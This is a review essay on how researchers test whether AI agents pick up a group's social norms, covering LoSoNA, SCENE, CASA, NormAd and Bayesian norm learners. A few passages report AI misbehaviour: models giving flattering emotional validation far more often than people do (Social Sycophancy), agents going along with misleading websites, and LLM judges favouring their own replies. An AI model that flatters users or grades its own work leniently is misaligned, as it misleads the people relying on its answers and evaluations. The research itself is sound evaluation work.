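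The models also had less information than the moderators. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because a moderator had reviewed the whole conversation, which the models could not see. This may partly explain why the models did badly even on undisputed cases. Alipour and colleagues suggest that better models may not solve the problem, because disputed cases are inherently difficult. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the text of a comment often does not determine the moderators' final decision. A more capable model with access to the conversation and earlier decisions might do better, except where the moderators have no settled answer.

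### Tests that treat a country as the group

Other researchers have tried to account for cultural differences by giving each country its own ground truth. Two tests from 2024 take this approach, although their results are for models that are now old.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one of them, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In Egypt the expected answer is "unacceptable", because leaving a little food is a sign of abundance and appreciation there. The stories don't name the country, so Rao and colleagues could vary how much they told the model about the norm.

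| What the model was told | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 51–56% | not tested |
| The country and a general value, such as respect for the host's effort | 59–63% | 92% |
| The specific rule | 82–88% | 96% |

As in the later SNIC test, models did much better once they had the rule. The human result in the middle row comes from three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea, who judged twelve stories about their own country, while the models had to answer for all 75 countries. This is a fair standard for an agent meant to fit in with locals, but nobody showed that a person could reach 92% across all 75.

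The ground truth came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with community members. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only the dominant culture of each country. GPT-4 Turbo turned its entries into stories. Stories where the right answer was "neither" used norms from a different part of the world, which were assumed not to apply. This produced some doubtful labels. In a story set in Mexico, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the correct answer is "neither". A model that is given only the country and calls this acceptable is marked wrong, although many Mexicans would presumably agree with its answer.

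In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested agents that use websites. Their test, CASA, covers 17 countries and two settings, an online shop and a discussion forum. In some tasks the user's request breaks a norm. For example, a user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby, but giving someone a clock there suggests seeing them off at death. The agent should point this out. In other tasks the request is harmless but the website is the problem. For example, the user asks for a gift and the shop shows only clocks. The agent passes if it looks elsewhere or stops.

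Agents recognised fewer than 10% of the norm-breaking requests, and they went along with the misleading websites more than 40% of the time. The same models did considerably better when Qiu and colleagues gave them the requests directly, without a website to operate. The models therefore had much of the knowledge but failed to use it while doing a task. NormAct later found a similar gap in newer models.

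GPT-4o wrote both the requests in CASA and the norms they broke. Two models filtered these, the researchers checked them against search results, and three native speakers per country confirmed what was left. GPT-4o also scored the agents' answers, so its scoring may have the same blind spots as the test it wrote. The researchers also discarded norms on which people within a country clearly disagreed. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it limits the test to questions with a settled answer, whereas Santy and colleagues deliberately looked for questions without one. Results from one kind of question may not hold for the other.

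Eriksson and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2026 by using people's own survey answers as ground truth, instead of a reference work or a model's summary. They also tested newer models, so their results are better evidence about current models than those of either 2024 test. But a national average is weak evidence about a particular group chat in Cairo, whose members may well finish everything on their plates.

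### Choosing the judges

A tester can use the majority's answer as the ground truth, record the whole distribution of answers, or ask members of the group that the agent has to join.

The majority label is the simplest option, and it gives each question one right answer. It works well where nearly everyone agrees. If 97 of 100 raters object to an act, the choice of raters probably matters little, unless the other three are the only members of the group whose norms are being tested. But if 68% approve, the label discards the most useful information, which is that about a third of the raters did not.

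Santy and colleagues recommend publishing every rater's answer separately. A tester can then check whether the model predicts that 68% of people approve or, better still, that 80% of group A and 20% of group B do. This needs far more ratings. Social Chemistry 101 has 400 rules that were each labelled by 50 raters, and doing the same for all its rules would take 14.6 million sets of labels. An agent also can't decide what to do from the distribution alone. If it knows only that 68% approve, it should go ahead when offending one person matters as much as pleasing another, but hold back when offending someone matters more than about 2.1 times as much (68/32). Somebody has to choose that weight, because the raters' answers don't supply it.

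A group's own members are the natural judges of its local norms, because a norm in the sense used here exists through the group's reactions. The votes on r/AmItheAsshole would have been a ground truth of this kind. But each group needs its own judges, a small group has few members to consult, and members may be unable to put their norms into words. Moderators are easier to consult, and their removals are themselves sanctions, but ordinary members may disagree with them. Complaints about moderators were a recurring theme in the disputed comments on Reddit. Deferring to members also means giving an agent full marks for fitting into a group whose norms are cruel.

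Disagreement among the judges limits a model's score, whichever judges the tester chooses. If 80% of them approve of an act, a model that must give one answer can match a randomly chosen judge at most 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen judges agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that scores 80% on such questions has therefore done as well as possible, but a tester who assumed a single right answer would conclude that it got a fifth of them wrong.

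## LoSoNA, a test of picking up a group chat's habits

In *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), named for "local social norm adaptation", a language model reads an invented group chat whose members follow a norm that none of them states, then writes the next message. Because the testers invent the group, they can decide what its norm is and don't have to settle disagreements among raters or moderators. The model writes only one reply, so it isn't acting as an agent in the full sense.

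People can already add ChatGPT to a group chat, and OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes teaching it when to respond and when to stay quiet. LoSoNA doesn't test whether a model can make that decision, because the model always has to write something.

### How a scenario is made

Winiarek and colleagues started with 22 norms and 17 types of event, such as exam results, a bug report or splitting a bill. Some norms ban things that assistants often do, such as apologising, hedging or showing enthusiasm. Others require something odd, such as an analogy in every explanation or sarcastic cheering at bad news. Not every norm makes sense for every event, which left 353 usable pairs.

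For a given pair, a generator writes a chat whose goal, such as finding the cause of a bug, is still unmet at the end. Two or three of the messages follow the norm, and most of the others are ordinary talk. The last message calls for a reply that will either follow the norm or break it.

The researchers then removed the demonstrations from a copy of each candidate and had Gemini 3 Pro Preview answer the same last message. If its answer followed the norm anyway, they discarded the candidate, since a model could pass it without learning anything from the chat. They read the remaining candidates themselves and accepted 38, each with 20 to 34 messages.

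One of the 38 takes place among master's students in macroeconomics who have just received their exam results. Toby announces that he has failed with 48, and Farah asks whether he went wrong in the dynamic programming section or the essay. Later Farah finds that she got 42 on the first paper, and Elena asks whether she used the wrong discount factor. Then Elena discovers that her 72 was a mistake and that her real mark is 45. The model, playing a student called Jian, has to reply.

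The hidden norm is to answer bad news with a practical or diagnostic question and offer no comfort. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by replying that the problem had to be a glitch in the portal and asking whether the marks for the separate parts had changed too. Qwen2.5-72B wrote "That's rough, Elena. Looks like there was a glitch," and failed because "That's rough" offers comfort.

### Scores under four prompts

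Eight models answered every scenario under four prompts. The plain prompt only asks for the next message. The second tells the model to reply only to the latest message and to use the earlier ones just to understand the situation. The third also asks for a reply to the latest message, but mentions the group's tone, relationships and "local habits". The fourth mentions how the group tends to respond and hints that the chat may contain a repeated local pattern or norm. None of the prompts reveals the norm.

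Each model wrote three replies for each combination of scenario and prompt, for a total of 3,648 replies (8 × 38 × 4 × 3). An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the norm and decided whether each reply followed it. A model passed a scenario if at least two of its three replies followed the norm.

| Scenarios passed | Plain | Latest message | Local habits | Hint of a norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 84.2% |
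| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 44.7% | 44.7% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 31.6% | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 32.6% | 32.2% | 46.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 14 of the 38 scenarios (36.8%) with the plain prompt. With the hint, it passed the same 14 and 18 more, which raised its score by 47.4 points to 84.2%. Claude Fable 5 rose by 34.2 points, and these two models account for most of the change in the average. The average of the other six rose only from 30.3% to 33.8%, and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell by 10.5 points.

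The test has only 38 scenarios, so each counts for 2.6 points and the uncertainty is large. Winiarek and colleagues put the 95% interval for Gemini's rise at 31.6 to 63.2 points. They calculated it by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new sets of scenarios from the original 38 and measuring how much the result varied. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small benchmarks, so this interval may be unreliable.

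If the hint made no difference, each scenario whose result changed would be equally likely to change for better or worse. For Gemini, all 18 changed for the better. The chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000, so the improvement is real for scenarios like these. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on seven scenarios and worse on three, and a result at least that good would happen by luck 17% of the time. Mistral did better on two and worse on five. A result at least that bad would happen by luck 23% of the time, so its decline may not be real.

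The smaller differences are even less reliable, because the reported gains and losses don't always match the overall scores. For example, Claude Fable 5's gains and losses add up to 32 scenarios, but its score of 81.6% corresponds to 31.

### What the hint tells a model

The hint doesn't identify the norm, so Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 must have worked out most of the norms from the chats. Most of their failures with the plain prompt therefore weren't due to a lack of ability.

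The third prompt also asks for a reply to the latest message and draws attention to local habits, but it doesn't suggest that there is a pattern to find. Gemini passed 18 scenarios with this prompt and Claude Fable 5 passed 17. The hint added 14 for each. General advice to fit in was apparently not enough, at least for these two models. About 10 points of Gemini's rise also appeared without any hint.

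One explanation is that the models don't look for a norm unless somebody suggests it. This would fit the results of NormAct, where agents often overlooked a familiar norm until the instruction included a reminder of it. But the hint is also evidence that the group has a norm. Suppose a model assumes that 5% of groups have a norm against comforting people, and that members answer bad news with a practical question 90% of the time in those groups and 30% of the time in others. Each practical reply then triples the odds that the group has the norm. Two such replies, as in the exam chat, raise the odds from 1:19 to 9:19, which is a probability of 32%.

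With these invented numbers, the model should still think comfort is probably welcome, and "That's rough, Elena" is a sensible reply. If the hint makes the model start at 50% instead, the same two replies bring it to 90%. Some of the plain-prompt failures may therefore be reasonable guesses from little evidence. Human scores would help settle this, but Winiarek and colleagues don't report any.

The small gains of the other six models are harder to explain. The models may not have found the norm, or they may have found it and still replied in their usual way. During development, the researchers tried a prompt that told the model to find earlier messages similar to the last one and imitate the replies to them. They say that such prompts can bring scores close to the ceiling, but they give no figures and don't say which models this applies to. Asking each model to state the norm after it had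 replied would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

### An assistant's usual manner

Models have a default manner that could override a norm they have noticed. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 3,027 personal advice questions to eight models, including GPT-4o. The models offered emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without criticism) in 76% of their replies, while people did so in 22%. These models are now old and the questions did not come from group chats, but the same habit made Qwen fail in the exam chat. Cheng and colleagues also found that the collections of preferred answers used to train models reward this behaviour, so the habit probably comes at least partly from training.

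Other LoSoNA norms conflict with an assistant's habit of being helpful. In a workplace chat, colleagues answer simple questions by naming the document that contains the answer. When a colleague asks which category to use for an education stipend, Qwen names a category and fails, while Gemini, given the hint, sends him to the HR wiki and passes.

An earlier benchmark by two of the same researchers, *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), gives better evidence of a default manner. It put six models into live chats with three or four simulated members and arranged the norms in opposing pairs. For example, one group expects members to address each other formally, while another expects informality. A model that adapted equally well to both would score about the same in each. Average compliance was 0.993 for informal address and 0.643 for formal address, and every model showed this gap. Models also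 did better where the group wanted full answers (0.913) than short ones (0.817). The models' mistakes mostly went in the same direction, so a shared habit is a more likely cause than a general inability to learn norms.

LoSoNA has no such pairing of results. When screening situations, the researchers deliberately kept those in which an ordinary assistant's reply breaks the norm. This makes the default manner look worse than it would in an average chat, where it is often fine. The 33.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often models would fit into real group chats.

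The screening also leaves it unclear how much the models learned from the chats under the plain prompt. It removed scenarios that Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed without demonstrations, but another model may have different habits. In one scenario, members of a running group defend anyone whom another member attacks. Qwen passed it by telling the attacker to stop, which it might have done in any group. Finding out would require running every model on each chat with and without the demonstrations. Claude Fable 5's lead under the plain prompt could reflect better learning or a default manner that differs more from Gemini's.

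### Gemini as screener and judge

Gemini models helped choose the scenarios and judged the replies, and a Gemini model had the highest score. The screening selected situations that a closely related model had failed, so it probably lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score under the plain prompt and left more room for the hint to improve it.

The judging could have favoured Gemini directly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that, much like LoSoNA's, give yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a reply that had failed a criterion if they had written the reply themselves. On a medical test, such preferences shifted scores by up to 10 points. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models and found that a judge's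 support for a reply rose by 3.4 to 8.4 points when the reply came from the judge's own family.

A bias of this size could decide whether Gemini or Claude Fable 5 comes first, since they are one scenario apart, but it can't easily explain a rise of 47.4 points. It would also affect Gemini's scores under both prompts. If the judge wrongly passes a fixed share of Gemini's failures, the score under the plain prompt is inflated more, because that prompt produces more failures, and the measured rise is smaller than the true one. Claude Fable 5 also improved greatly, although the judge came from another model family. Winiarek and colleagues scored all the replies again with Claude Opus 4.8 and report that the main pattern stayed the same.

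The researchers also checked 100 verdicts by hand and agreed with the judge on 85. The judge had passed 29 of the replies and the human auditor passed 38, so if the auditor was right, the judge was too strict and the true scores may be several points higher on average. But the researchers selected the scenarios and did the auditing themselves, and nobody outside the team has confirmed that the chats show the norms clearly.

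The team also has a commercial interest in the subject, since all three researchers work at Humalike, a company that sells tools for making agents behave more like people in groups. Its launch page, Product Hunt's *Humalike*, advertises a "Norms" tool and cites LoSoNA as research behind the products. The page also cites the project described in Jacniacki (2025). That paper, *Humanlike Multi-user Agent (HUMA)*, reports that people find its chat facilitator difficult to identify as nonhuman. Low scores for ordinary models help to sell the company's tools, but the main result weakens the case for buying them, because it suggests that some customers could get much of the benefit by adding a sentence to their prompt. The company has published the 38 scenarios, so others can repeat the test.

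### One reply and no reaction

The chats show members following a pattern, but the test includes no reaction to a model that departs from it. In the exam chat, for example, nobody offers sympathy and gets a cold answer. If a norm is defined as something that a group maintains through its reactions, the model has evidence only of a convention, or perhaps of two students who happened to ask practical questions. A model that passes has copied the right feature of the chat, but it may not have learned whether members would object to a departure from it.

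Winiarek and colleagues chose this format so that every model would face exactly the same chat. If the conversation continued, the result would also depend on how strongly the simulated members reacted and whether they gave the model another chance. The format suits a controlled comparison, but it excludes the mistakes from which newcomers usually learn. Li and colleagues make those mistakes central to NormGym by having the group publicly sanction each breach.

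SCENE does let the chat continue after a breach. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down in 84.3% of episodes where the group objected, and Mistral Medium 3.1 in 57.6%. Models responded more often to direct criticism (80.4%) than to mockery that parodied their words (61.4%). But an apology alone counted as backing down, so a model could score well without identifying what it had done wrong.

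## The community debate experiment, where breaches are met with silence

LoSoNA stops after the model's first reply, so nobody in the chat can react to it. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, every message can draw a sanction. A newcomer discusses exam questions with two background agents that follow a hidden norm. These agents share their reasoning if the newcomer's latest message obeys the norm and answer "No response" if it doesn't.

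### Silence as a sanction

The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the background agents are GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Each agent first answers alone and then revises its answer over three rounds of discussion. The newcomer has a reason to fit in, because it answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. Its instructions don't mention a norm, but they encourage debate and tell it to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if the others won't engage.

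A run covers 50 questions. The newcomer mostly watches during the first debate, then takes part more over the run, until it always does by the last debate. The background agents never break the norm, so the newcomer sees only its own messages punished, unlike the newcomer in the NormGym test by Li and colleagues.

In this experiment, silence always means a breach, so the newcomer only has to work out which norm it has broken. There are 48 possible norms. Even a newcomer that had a list of them would need up to six messages to find the right one from silence alone, because each reaction can at best halve the possibilities (five reactions can distinguish at most 32 norms, and six can distinguish 64). A real newcomer has no such list, but it can look for the norm in the background agents' messages, which always contain it.

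### The 48 norms

Wynn and colleagues took 38 of the norms from the kind of formatting and wording instructions that researchers use to test instruction following. For example, a message may have to include a lightning-bolt emoji, stay under 30 words or use the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten norms involve made-up words. In one community every message begins with "gramblix", and in another "drendal" replaces "and". A program can check all 48 norms, so the scores, unlike LoSoNA's, don't depend on an LLM judge.

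The researchers describe the norms as absent from training data. This is true of "gramblix" but doubtful for some of the others, because assistants often begin with "Great question!" or a greeting without being told to, and they often write three or more paragraphs. Newcomers followed the "at least three paragraphs" norm most often (65.8%). Winiarek and colleagues screened LoSoNA's scenarios for norms that a model would follow anyway, and a similar check here would have shown how much of that compliance was learned.

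### Memory without a module

In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt included a record of what it sent and received in its last ten debates. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%, well below that in a control condition where the background agents shared their reasoning regardless of what the newcomer wrote. Wynn and colleagues report that a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, was also largely unable to follow the norms with memory alone. They conclude that models need a "normative module", a separate component for working out norms and applying them.

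The record may be part of the difficulty, because it shows the newcomer its failed messages word for word. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested how six small models respond to a failed tool call, such as a request to a program with a missing argument. Given four possible calls, the models assigned the wrong one a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after seeing it fail. Most of this rise came from having the text of the call in the prompt, and the error message had little influence. Rereading its own ignored messages from ten debates could similarly make the newcomer more likely to write another like them. But the largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the newcomer, and this mechanism is a less likely explanation for Claude Sonnet's failure.

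A simpler explanation is that nobody told the newcomer to look for a norm. In LoSoNA, two models scored much higher when given a hint that the chat might contain one. Three of the four modules that Wynn and colleagues later tested include a similar hint, and the fourth includes an instruction to imitate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a separate module is necessary, since memory plus one more sentence in the prompt might have worked as well.

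### Four modules

A module passes the newcomer's draft to a language model that may be stronger than the newcomer, and returns an edited message. The four designs differ in what that model reads and whether it must state the norm.

*Direct edit* is the simplest module. The model reads transcripts of the background agents' conversations and edits the draft to match the communication patterns in them, without ever stating a norm. This module did best, with messages following the norm 61.4% of the time on average.

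In *infer then edit*, the model first reads the transcripts and summarises the community's criteria in one or two sentences. A second call edits the draft to fit this summary, but receives only the summary and the draft, so it can't correct a summary that is wrong or vague. For a community that required the phrase "As an AI language model", one summary mentioned the phrase but also included a requirement for clear and precise reasoning in line with "standard economic or scientific principles".

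The *theory of mind* module, named after the ability to work out what others believe, compares the background agents' messages with the newcomer's. It records what the newcomer believes the norm to be and what it is unsure about. It then estimates what each background agent believes and how strongly that agent is teaching or enforcing the norm. A final call combines these results into a revised norm, which guides the next edit. With two background agents, each update takes five calls to the model.

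The *contrastive* module also compares the two sides, but focuses on sanctions. One call classifies the background agents' replies by whether they address the exam question at all, which separates answers from refusals. Another compares the background agents' messages with newcomer messages that received a refusal, to find the smallest rule that explains the difference. Later calls check this rule against new evidence and revise it.

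Results depended heavily on the model inside the module.

| Model in the module | All norms | Norms that need one insertion | Repeated-word norms | Infer then edit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.685 | 0.832 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.358 | 0.519 | 0.191 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.345 | 0.467 | 0.153 | 0.119 |

Wynn and colleagues give no overall average for the theory of mind and contrastive modules. If the averages in the table weight all four modules equally, those two together come to about 0.48, between direct edit and infer then edit (0.27). In a smaller test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, the theory of mind module scored 20.0% and infer then edit scored 2.1%. The researchers also tried adding estimates of what the background agents thought of the newcomer, confidence scores, or both to the theory of mind module. None of these raised the score by more than 1.1 points,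 a negligible gain given the standard error of about 15 points.

Some of the low scores may come from the modules' instructions. The contrastive module's editing prompt calls for plain text "with no special characters", yet a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. With Qwen3 8B, this module followed the star symbol norm 79.2% of the time but never followed the star emoji norm. The theory of mind module has a similar problem, because its prompts include an instruction to ignore differences in length, and two of the norms are limits on length. The model must also judge whether every newcomer message breaks the supposed rule. Once the newcomer has started to comply, the answer is no even for the correct rule, which could lead the model to abandon it. The researchers acknowledge both problems with the theory of mind prompts.

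### Easy and hard norms

| What the norm requires | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 0.608 |
| Inserting a made-up word, or placing one at the start or end | about 0.45 |
| Using a word at least a given number of times | 0.418 |
| Controlling the whole message, such as its length | 0.317 |
| Replacing a word with a made-up one | 0.301 |
| Meeting an exact count | 0.172 |

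Newcomers included the ± symbol 65.4% of the time, but used "true" exactly twice only 4.6% of the time and replaced "and" with "drendal" 12.0% of the time. (These figures come from the appendix's list of individual norms. The accompanying text gives higher rates for several of the same norms, including 79.0% against 54.5% for a check mark, without explaining the difference.)

Exact counts are hard both to infer and to follow. If the background agents always use "true" twice, the norm could be "exactly twice" or "at least twice", and a newcomer can find out which only by using it three times and seeing whether anyone answers. The norm of replacing "and" is easy to describe, but following it requires attention in every sentence. Wynn and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, don't report what happens when a module is told the norm, so it isn't clear how many of these failures come from not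 inferring it.

Results for single norms are also erratic, so averages over many norms are more trustworthy than any single score. With Qwen3 8B, direct edit followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time and the rule to begin with "zorbax" 1.6% of the time, though the rules differ only in the invented word. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from how the model splits up the words or from what the newcomer happened to see in that run.

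The averages also include debates from when the newcomer is still learning. A newcomer that never followed the norm in its first ten debates and always followed it in the next forty would score 0.8. A score of 0.6 could therefore describe an agent that is fairly reliable by the end, or one that follows the norm about 60% of the time throughout.

### Habits that nobody enforces

To test for over-imitation, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents their own habits. They drew these habits from the same list as the norms, but nobody enforces them. For example, one agent might always include a star when the norm requires a lightning bolt. They counted an interaction as over-imitation if the newcomer copied any of these habits.

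The paper shows the copying rates in a chart without stating the numbers, but it reports that the better a model followed the norm, the more habits it copied. The contrastive and theory of mind modules also copied a lot, though somewhat less than infer then edit. Many models copied habits more often than they followed the norm.

This last comparison looks worse than it is. The published examples include a community with one norm and three habits. Suppose a newcomer copies each of the four behaviours half the time, independently of the others. It follows the norm in 50% of interactions but copies at least one habit in 87.5% of them (1 − 0.5³). Copying would appear more common than compliance even though the newcomer treats all four behaviours alike. Some habits also occur by accident, such as using the word "side", which anyone might do when explaining an answer.

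For direct edit, over-imitation is almost no evidence of what the model understands, because the model is instructed to be consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and a star in every other message is one of those patterns. The theory of mind and contrastive modules provide better evidence because they are prompted to find the simplest rule that explains the difference between the two sides. The theory of mind prompt adds that the norm should appear in every background agent's message. In the community with three habits, the theory of mind module nevertheless concluded that every response must include the lightning bolt, the star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", so it found the norm but failed to separate it from the habits. In another community, which required a star, the contrastive module missed the norm and concluded that all responses must include "velmish".

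The transcripts contained the evidence to do better. If one background agent uses a star, the other doesn't, and both get answers, then the star isn't required. The theory of mind module received the messages without their senders' names, which made this inference unnecessarily hard, but it could still have detected that some messages had no star.

Copying everything is also a sensible policy when it has no downside. A newcomer that thinks there is a 5% chance that the star is required loses nothing by including it, and risks losing access to the others' reasoning by leaving it out. But copying everything stops the newcomer from learning which behaviour is the norm. If it includes all four behaviours, it always gets an answer, and the answer is consistent with any of the four being the norm. To learn more, it has to leave some out and risk being ignored. A message with only two of them rules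 out half the candidates whether or not it gets an answer, and a second message that includes only one of the remaining two identifies the norm.

### Making the habits expensive

Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying use up words that the newcomer needed for the exam question. They capped its messages at 200 words and told both the newcomer and the module about the cap. They then replaced the background agents' small habits with ten long ones, such as opening with a fourteen-line Shakespearean sonnet, setting out at least twelve numbered steps, or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet. A sonnet takes up about 110 words, so a newcomer that copies it has fewer than half of its words left. A newcomer that knew which behaviour mattered would leave out the sonnet and still follow the norm.

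Nearly all combinations of module and model got much worse at both the norm and the exam. For Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both measures fell by over 50% with every module. The researchers conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

The cap could explain this directly only if obeying the norm took a lot of words, which it mostly doesn't. None of the 48 norms requires more than 200 words, and adding a lightning bolt takes almost no space. However, restating a long question before answering can use up much of the allowance, and four norms require something at the end of the message, which is the first part cut if the message runs over. (The appendix also reports results for norms outside the 48, including one that requires more than 200 words. Newcomers followed it 2% of the time, which isn't surprising, because their standard instructions ask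 for fewer than 200 words even when copying is free.) The limits of 30 and 50 words raise a different problem, because a background agent can't write a sonnet within them.

A better objection is that the version with the strictly enforced cap also filled the transcripts with sonnets and timelines. A lightning bolt is harder to notice among them, even for a newcomer that wouldn't write poetry itself. Testing the long habits without the cap would show how much of the fall comes from this distraction, but the researchers don't report doing so.

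The researchers also infer that copying continued, mainly because performance fell most where copying had been most common. But a module told to save words might instead have stopped copying everything, including the norm. The model would still have failed to tell the norm from the habits, but it would have responded to the instruction to save words, which the researchers say it did not. Publishing the rate at which newcomers copied the long habits would show which explanation is right.

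### The comparison with children

Psychologists first used the term over-imitation for people, mostly children, who copy actions that plainly do nothing to achieve the goal. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, copying indiscriminately lets children quickly pick up conventions and rituals, which have no obvious function and are hard to discover by practising alone.

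Wynn and colleagues argue that children, unlike models, copy selectively. They rely mainly on a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, which found that preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a material cost. Wynn and colleagues argue that models do not make this adjustment.

The evidence on children is more limited than this suggests. As Zhao (2023) points out, copying has very little downside for the child in almost all published studies of imitation, and only a few have given it a large one. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) describe preschoolers as "faithful, flexible, and persistent overimitators" and found that older children over-imitated more than younger ones. Children who copy a great deal can evidently still grow up to understand and follow norms.

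Copying also makes different demands on children and language models. A child who has to give up something it wants can see what it loses by copying. A language model has to plan the length of a message before writing it, and the low scores for exact counts suggest that models are bad at this kind of planning. Nobody has run the debate with people, so there is no direct evidence that a child or an adult would find the lightning bolt among the sonnets.

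The correlation between norm-following and copying doesn't distinguish models from children either. Wynn and colleagues say children over-imitate because they mistake pointless actions for norms. A model that made the same mistake would also show both behaviours together, and the theory of mind module's list of four requirements looks like an example of it.

### Mimicry or a weak test

The newcomer's small size matters less than one might expect, because the module's model mostly finds and applies the norm. But the modules' models were also modest. Of the three reported in the appendix, the largest, with 31 billion parameters, scored almost twice as high as the other two. Wynn and colleagues claim that the gap in normative competence isn't merely a matter of scale or prompting, but their results don't support this. The largest model followed more norms but also copied more habits, so better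 models may not solve the problem by themselves. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and several of the prompts hindered the modules that used them.

Their narrower finding, that these models fail to separate a norm from the habits around it, is well supported. It holds even for modules that look for the simplest rule, and it appears in both the modules' written descriptions of the norm and the edited messages. The experiment doesn't show that the models can't make the distinction, because none of the modules gave them a good way to investigate it. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should address whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a given behaviour. A newcomer could find out by leaving out the star once and seeing whether anyone replied. The modules never did so on purpose, since their only task was to make each message comply.

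## NormGym, where arbitrary norms are learned from public sanctions

The modules in Wynn and colleagues' experiment never tested their guesses about the norm. An ideal learner would consider several possible norms and revise the probability of each with new evidence. Researchers had worked out how to do this before anyone tried it with language models. Their work is a useful standard for NormGym, in which Li and colleagues put a newcomer into a simulated café with a hidden norm and public sanctions.

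### What an ideal learner would do

Norms are easier to learn than personal tastes in one respect. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) points out that a norm applies to everyone, so an observer can combine evidence from many people. If six customers all walk past the nearest door, each may have a private reason, but one shared rule would explain what all six did.

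*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner built on this idea, set in a simulated orchard beside a river that slowly fills with dirt. The learner starts with 68 possible norms, such as not picking apples on someone else's land, and gives each a prior probability of 5%. It then watches three experienced agents who follow five of these norms.

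To update its beliefs, the learner needs the probability of an action under a given norm. It assumes that the other agents pursue their own interests but assign negative value to a breach. If norm *ν* holds, the probability of action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(*Q*^*ν*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q*^*ν* is the action's long-run value to the agent, including the negative value of any breach. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by this probability.

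Suppose an agent has two options that are equally attractive except that one breaks the candidate norm, which loses the agent 1 point in these experiments. The agent picks the compliant option with probability 0.5 if the norm does not exist and 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 0.73, if it does. Each compliant choice therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.46 (0.73/0.5), and each breach multiplies them by 0.54. Eight compliant choices make the norm more likely than not, and sixteen bring its probability to 95%, the level at which the learner starts to obey it.

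The learner picked up most of the five norms within 300 steps, but it also accepted many that nobody followed. By the end it had accepted 83% of the true norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were true. Some of the false ones were side effects of other behaviour. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that and concluded that moving then was forbidden. Other false norms overlapped with a true one. The learner judged each norm separately, so accepting one didn't lower its confidence in near-duplicates.

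Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents never punish each other. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) had already shown how to include sanctions. It compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms, using three probabilities: that somebody notices a breach, that an observed breach draws a sanction, and that someone gets punished for an unrelated reason. Suppose these are independent and equal to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01. A move that breaks the candidate norm then draws a punishment with a probability of about 0.41 if the norm holds, and 0.01 if there is no norm.

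A punished move therefore multiplies the odds that the norm holds by about 41, while an unpunished one multiplies them by 0.6. When sanctions are unreliable, a sanction is much stronger evidence than its absence. But if every breach draws a sanction, a single unpunished instance of the move rules out the norm.

### A café with a hidden norm

NormGym makes sanctions certain and public. A red cross appears over the offender for one step. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) had already defined games in which all players receive a signal about who has been punished, which it compares to gossip.

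The benchmark has ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a library, each drawn as a grid. Between six and ten agents share the space, and their shirt colours show which of three social groups they belong to. Each agent has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At every step an agent moves one cell or waits.

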